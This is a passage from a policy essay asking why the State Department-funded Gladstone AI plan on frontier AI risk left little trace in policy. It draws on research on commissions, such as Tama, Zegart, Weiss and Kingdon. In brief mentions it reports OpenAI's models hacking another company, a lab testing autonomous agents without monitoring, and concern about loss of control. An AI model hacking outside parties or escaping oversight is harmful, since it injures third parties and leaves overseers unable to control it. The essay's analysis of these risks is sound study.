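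The three cases are also a biased sample, because they were chosen knowing that governments had acted on them. Other commissions have surely drafted bills and had keen sponsors without any government acting on their proposals, and leaving them out may make drafting and sponsorship look more effective than they are. Whether a report seems to have failed also depends on when it is judged. In August 2001 the Hart-Rudman proposal looked like a failure, yet the law creating the department came only 22 months after the commission's final report. By early December 2026 governments had had the Gladstone plan for 33 months.

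## Which explanations fit the evidence

Governments ignore most of the advice they receive, so the Gladstone plan's apparent lack of influence may need less explanation than its publicity suggests. The commissioned reports from California, Washington and London that led to action are exceptions. Research on how officials use reports shows roughly what normally happens to them and which explanations deserve the most attention.

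### What usually happens to a report

The sociologist Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven ways officials can use research, including directly, conceptually and symbolically. She thought direct use was rare because officials with the authority to act must face a definite decision that depends on information, and clear findings must reach them in time without offending strong political interests. The State Department bureau's decision on whether to monitor AI met some of these conditions, but the proposal to license AI developers met almost none, because the officials who received it lacked the authority to decide on it.

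In an earlier article, Weiss argued that officials use research more to orient themselves to problems than to find solutions. Conaway, who has spent a career connecting research with policy, thinks the first kind of use, called conceptual use, is probably far more common than direct use.

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why governments take up some ideas and not others. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood come together, and it usually closes soon. Advocates therefore do best if they prepare a proposal beforehand.

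Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the largest study of American security commissions, covers all 51 that reported from 1981 through 2006. Tama interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials. He checked whether the government had at least partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years, and asked interviewees to rate each commission's effect on policy from one to five. The median score was 2.95, according to a set of reviews of the book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*). The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

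Tama found that commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch rather than Congress created them, and if their task was narrow. According to his averages, as reported by the think tank FDD (2025), governments carried out about half of the recommendations of executive commissions set up in response to a crisis, and fully adopted around 31% of those from commissions set up without one.

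Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reached a much bleaker conclusion. *9/11* (Zegart 2007) describes two years spent tracking every unclassified proposal for intelligence reform between 1991 and 2001. Twelve studies had made 340 recommendations, and 268 of them (79%) had led to no action before the attacks of September 2001. Agencies had fully carried out only 35, most of them suggestions to study the problem further. Zegart also analysed twenty years of presidential commissions and told KPBS (2010), a public broadcaster, that they were "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but had great political value.

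The two sets of results can be reconciled. The decade Zegart studied came before the crisis that made intelligence reform urgent, and the twelve studies included think tank reports and the FBI's own strategic plan as well as commission reports. Tama's ratings may also be too high, because many of the raters had served on commissions. Without a crisis, then, governments seem to adopt somewhere between a tenth and a third of what such reports recommend.

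Gladstone AI probably had worse odds of influencing policy than a commission does. Tama defines a commission as a temporary panel that Congress or the executive branch creates, with at least one private citizen as a member. A company under contract does not fit this definition. He also argues that commissions get their influence from independence, prestige and bipartisan membership much more than from technical knowledge, which is mainly what Gladstone AI offered.

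### Power, replies and sponsors

The State Department bureau that hired Gladstone AI could not license companies or ban training runs. If this lack of authority were the main obstacle, proposals within the department's own powers, such as the diplomatic ones, should have done better than those that needed Congress. Nobody has linked any of the department's diplomacy to the plan, and the department has not disclosed what the bureau decided about monitoring AI. The bureau's lack of authority therefore explains the missing laws but not the lack of visible results inside the department. Proposals can also succeed when the client lacks the power to carry them out. The defence secretary who chartered the Hart-Rudman Commission could not merge the Coast Guard with the Customs Service, but Congress eventually put both in one department.

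No official had a public duty to reply to Gladstone AI either. British ministers answered all 50 of Matt Clifford's recommendations, though some of their answers committed them to very little. A serious demand for replies can lead to change, as it did with the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush created in 2004 largely to relieve political pressure over the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Bush ordered agency heads to tell Frances Townsend, the White House homeland security adviser, how they planned to carry out each of the commission's 74 proposals, and she met them often to press them on those they resisted. According to Tama, within about a year the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed.

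The order to reply worked because the president wanted the reforms and Townsend kept asking about them. Without that support, a formal duty to reply might have produced only a polite refusal from the State Department. But even a refusal would have left a record, so the absence of such a duty explains the lack of a record better than it explains the lack of action.

A bill needs a member of Congress to introduce it, and no member publicly adopted the Gladstone plan. The Hart-Rudman commission had a sponsor in the House, Mac Thornberry, and California's working group had one in the state senate, Scott Wiener. FDD points to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission as an apparent exception to Tama's findings, because Congress created it without a specific crisis. Four of its members were sitting legislators who could introduce its proposals themselves.

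But legislators on a commission can also bring their disputes with them. Twelve of the eighteen members of the 2010 fiscal commission sat in Congress, and only eleven members endorsed its final proposals. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, blames the division partly on the partisan pressure members faced. The Gladstone plan may also have lacked a sponsor because members of Congress disliked its demands or had never read it, in which case the missing sponsor was itself a result of other problems.

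### Large demands and industry opposition

TIME reported that the Harris brothers knew many in the industry would find their recommendations overzealous. If the report had little effect because it asked for too much, its modest proposals should have fared better than the ban it sought on training above a compute threshold, and they did. Federal officials expanded model testing and set priorities for safety research. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a compute ban, and on open-weight models the administration moved in the opposite direction from the report's recommendations.

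This pattern is less helpful than it appears, because the government had already begun most of the modest measures. Some modest proposals that were new also produced no visible results. Congress had not passed protection for AI whistleblowers by late 2025, and no agency has published contingency plans for an AI emergency. Meanwhile, the chip bills, among the stricter measures Congress considered, came closest to passing. They restrict trade with a rival country, which appeals to many politicians who dislike regulating American companies.

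Large demands might also delay a report's influence rather than prevent it. Seminar notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare describe a finding that people made more use of research that challenged the status quo, but wanted time to rethink before changing what they did when the research overturned accepted ideas. If the same is true here, 33 months may be too short a time to judge a proposal to ban some training runs.

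Industry opposition is harder to separate from the size of the demands, since larger demands cost companies more. There is no public record of a campaign against the plan itself, but this is only weak evidence that lobbying didn't block it, because there was no bill based on the plan for companies to fight. Companies did weaken related measures. Trade groups helped get independent audits removed from California's SB 53, and in 2025 Nvidia got a chip measure taken out of the defence bill with White House backing.

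Industry opposition explains some of the details lawmakers dropped, but not why they never took up the Gladstone plan. The companies did not all want the same policies. OpenAI argued for licences in 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic wanted a legal process that would let the government block unsafe releases. The chip bills also advanced in late 2026 despite Nvidia's earlier objections.

Opponents could have damaged FAISA, the plan's licensing agency, even if Congress had created it. *Implementing Change* (Zegart 2011) explains that the losing side in Congress usually has a say in how a new agency is designed, and can burden it with rules that make it work badly.

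### Evidence for sceptics

Mowshowitz, who already shared most of the authors' fears, examined why the plan's case for danger would not persuade an informed sceptic. On loss of control, the plan referred readers to theoretical arguments made elsewhere, which such a sceptic would already have considered. It also cited well-known researchers who were worried and acknowledged others, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who were not. Mowshowitz thought these appeals to authority cancelled out.

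The plan's main new evidence was its interviews with about 200 people. Mowshowitz counted three alarming accounts in the passage about laboratories being unprepared for a loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these came from the three most worried people, describing their greatest fears. If the other 197 thought everything was fine, the three accounts would not be very frightening. One account described a laboratory that had tested new autonomous agents without any monitoring or controls. Mowshowitz considered this a terrible precedent, but accepted that the risk at the time may have been minimal. He wanted percentages and other systematic evidence, which would be "more difficult to fake or slant".

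The objection can be put in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if alarm is common ÷ chance of the evidence if alarm is rare)

Suppose, for illustration, that Gladstone interviewed 60 laboratory employees, and that 42 of them think their employer is unprepared if alarm is common, but only six do if it is rare. Gladstone could easily find three alarmed employees to quote in either case, so the quotations are about equally likely whether alarm is common or rare. A sceptic who began with odds of 1 to 4 that alarm was common should therefore stay at about 1 to 4. A statement that 42 of the 60 were alarmed would be much stronger evidence, because it could not be true if only six were.

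The report's lack of numbers was an avoidable weakness. Its interviewees needed anonymity, but a percentage identifies nobody and is safer to publish than a quotation that a colleague might recognise. A percentage would still have been imperfect evidence, since worried employees may be more willing to talk. Gladstone AI could have reduced that problem by saying how it found its interviewees and how many people declined.

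However, Mowshowitz thought the government's name on the cover might help with newcomers, and there is some evidence that it encouraged people who already took the subject seriously. According to Krietzberg, the campaign group Control AI welcomed the report as a sign that the issue was being taken seriously "at the highest levels".

Knowing that the State Department had paid for the report was probably more persuasive to an official with no settled opinion than a table of percentages. It was much less likely to persuade a critic such as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House adviser who said in 2023 that there was "no science" in claims about extinction from AI. Congress would also have needed sceptics' votes to pass a law as demanding as the one the report proposed, and the State Department's funding gave them no new reason to agree.

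If weak evidence held the plan back, officials should have responded once the evidence improved. In 2026 they did respond to Anthropic's Mythos model, which they could test for its ability to find security flaws. They concentrated on hacking, the danger for which they had the best evidence. California's working group relied on an international scientific report for its account of the risks, and the officials who wrote SB 53 readily cited the group.

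Still, good evidence is often not enough to change policy. Zegart found that 84% of the 340 recommendations in studies from before the September 11 attacks dealt with just four weaknesses, including poor sharing of information between agencies. Agencies mostly ignored those studies, and official inquiries after the attacks identified the same weaknesses.

### Access to the full text

Restricted access to the full plan does not seem to have mattered a great deal. Licensing was in the public summary and still failed, as did the open-weight ban, which appeared only in the full text. The State Department had the whole document and could pass it to other agencies, and congressional staff could ask for a copy.

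Wide circulation does not guarantee influence. According to Tama, the Kerner Commission's 1968 report on urban riots sold more than two million copies without producing any significant change in policy. Restricted access may have reduced citations of the Gladstone AI report, since busy staff prefer a document they can link to and check, but it is unlikely to have prevented a law based on the report.

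### Earlier measures and a new president

Much of what the plan recommended was already happening. If officials were just continuing their own work, later measures should resemble the plan without citing it or borrowing its language. Model testing, reporting by developers and chip controls all fit this pattern. This explanation accounts very well for the lack of traces in those areas, but it doesn't apply to FAISA or the ban on training, neither of which the government had begun.

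The change of administration in January 2025 does not appear to be the main cause, because the Biden administration had not adopted any of the distinctive measures in Gladstone's plan before it left. Trump did end the reporting duty and rescind the worldwide rule on chip exports, but both had origins outside the plan.

Frequent turnover would have been a problem even without a change of party. The median Cabinet secretary stays for 3.3 years, according to figures in Zegart's 2011 chapter, and the plan's licensing law was at least four years away. Most of the senior officials who received the plan would have left before that stage began.

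A new president can also revive a report. George W. Bush rejected the Iraq Study Group's main proposals in 2006, but Tama writes that Barack Obama, then a senator, adopted them and later based his administration's policy on them. One reviewer in the roundtable on Tama's book thought this gave the group too much credit. If Tama is right, the Gladstone plan could still influence a future administration.

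### The absence of a crisis

If governments needed a crisis before they would act, we would expect little action before the alarms of 2026 and much more afterwards. This explanation fits the timing better than any other. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the administration was considering checks on models before release. After OpenAI's models hacked another company, members of Congress proposed powers to shut models down. These measures resemble parts of Gladstone's plan that had made no progress for two years.

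However, the alarms were mild by the standards of research on commissions. Tama defines a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal. The Mythos announcement was neither, since it revealed what a model could do, not harm it had done. The OpenAI incident came closer but was nothing like the attacks of 2001. This may be one reason the 2026 alarms led to executive action and bills, but not to a federal law on frontier models by early December.

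The lack of a crisis also cannot explain why nobody turned to the Gladstone plan once the alarms came. After the September 2001 attacks, journalists revived the Hart-Rudman report, and Senator Joseph Lieberman called its two chairmen to testify. Mark Beall still had access to Congress in 2026, but there is no public sign that anyone in government returned to the plan he co-wrote.

*Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, a later article by Tama, helps explain this. Even when a crisis creates demand for reform, politicians often need a single proposal to agree on, and a unanimous report by respected people from both parties can provide one. The Gladstone plan came from a small contractor, and by 2026 its worked examples, based on GPT-4, looked very dated. Lawmakers also had plenty of newer proposals.

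Erik Dahl, another reviewer in the roundtable, observed that crises are most likely to lead to reform when the proposed changes are already on the political agenda. Hart-Rudman's proposed homeland security agency was on that agenda before the attacks, but no member of Congress had put the Gladstone plan into a bill.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out explanations that are hard to compare across the cases, such as the quality of the evidence.

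| Case | Client's power over the measures | New burden on companies | Sponsor in the legislature | Crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone plan | Little | Heavy | None known | None until the alarms of 2026 | No public trace |
| California working group | Strong | Light | Wiener | No | State law within about three months |
| National Security Commission on AI | Strong | Mostly light | Leaders of defence committees | No | About 20% carried out by 2024 |
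| Clifford's plan | Strong | Light | Ministers led | No | Government counted 38 of 50 commitments as met |
| Hart-Rudman, before September 2001 | Little | Light | Thornberry | No | A bill and hearings |
| Hart-Rudman, after September 2001 | Little | Light | Thornberry and Lieberman | Yes | New department |

The two Hart-Rudman rows give the clearest evidence about the effect of a crisis, because the report and its House sponsor were the same in both. The September 11 attacks changed the outcome, although they also brought in Lieberman, a more powerful sponsor. The California, British and AI commission cases show that a crisis is unnecessary when the client has power and the proposals cost companies little.

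The Gladstone plan was at a disadvantage in every column, and with only five reports to compare, we cannot tell which disadvantage mattered most. The most plausible explanation combines several causes. Before 2026 there was too little pressure to adopt anything as burdensome as a licence. When the pressure came, officials already had other tools and advisers, and no one in Congress had a bill based on the plan. Weak evidence and restricted access probably made the plan a little easier to overlook.

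### Influence that leaves no record

All of this assumes that the plan had little influence, which the public record cannot prove. There is a reasonable case that it changed how some officials think. Some participants in Gladstone AI's interviews and workshops may have begun to treat loss of control as a security problem and carried the idea into later jobs. If Weiss is right about how officials use research, they may have forgotten where they first heard it.

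Research on commissions gives this case some support. Loch Johnson, a reviewer in the roundtable who had worked on an intelligence commission, pointed out that some reports lead to dull administrative changes that the press and even careful researchers miss, especially in secret fields. The Robb-Silberman Commission looked useless to many commentators when it reported, and *The New York Times* wrote that the commission could have saved paper by not publishing. The reforms the commission had caused became much clearer after Tama interviewed the officials involved.

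But the same officials could have learned about loss of control from many other people. Public statements by leading researchers had made the idea familiar by mid-2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing it openly. Also, if no finding could count against the claim of hidden influence, the same claim could be made too easily about any report.

The best evidence of whether the report influenced officials would be the bureau's own file on whether to monitor AI, including any memo recording which parts of the plan officials accepted or rejected. Drafts of later orders might contain the plan's distinctive terms even if the final versions do not. Dated notes from before and after the workshops could show whether attendees changed their minds, and comparing them with similar officials who did not attend would be even better. If both groups came to worry about loss of control at the same time,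 the workshops probably made little difference.

Interviews would help too, particularly if the interviewer asked officials what had shaped their views before mentioning Gladstone AI. The most convincing witnesses would be people with no reason to flatter the company. In Tama's study, a senior FBI official admitted that the bureau had opposed the reorganisation and agreed that it happened because the Robb-Silberman Commission had prompted Bush to push for it. Nobody has yet published comparable testimony about the Gladstone plan.
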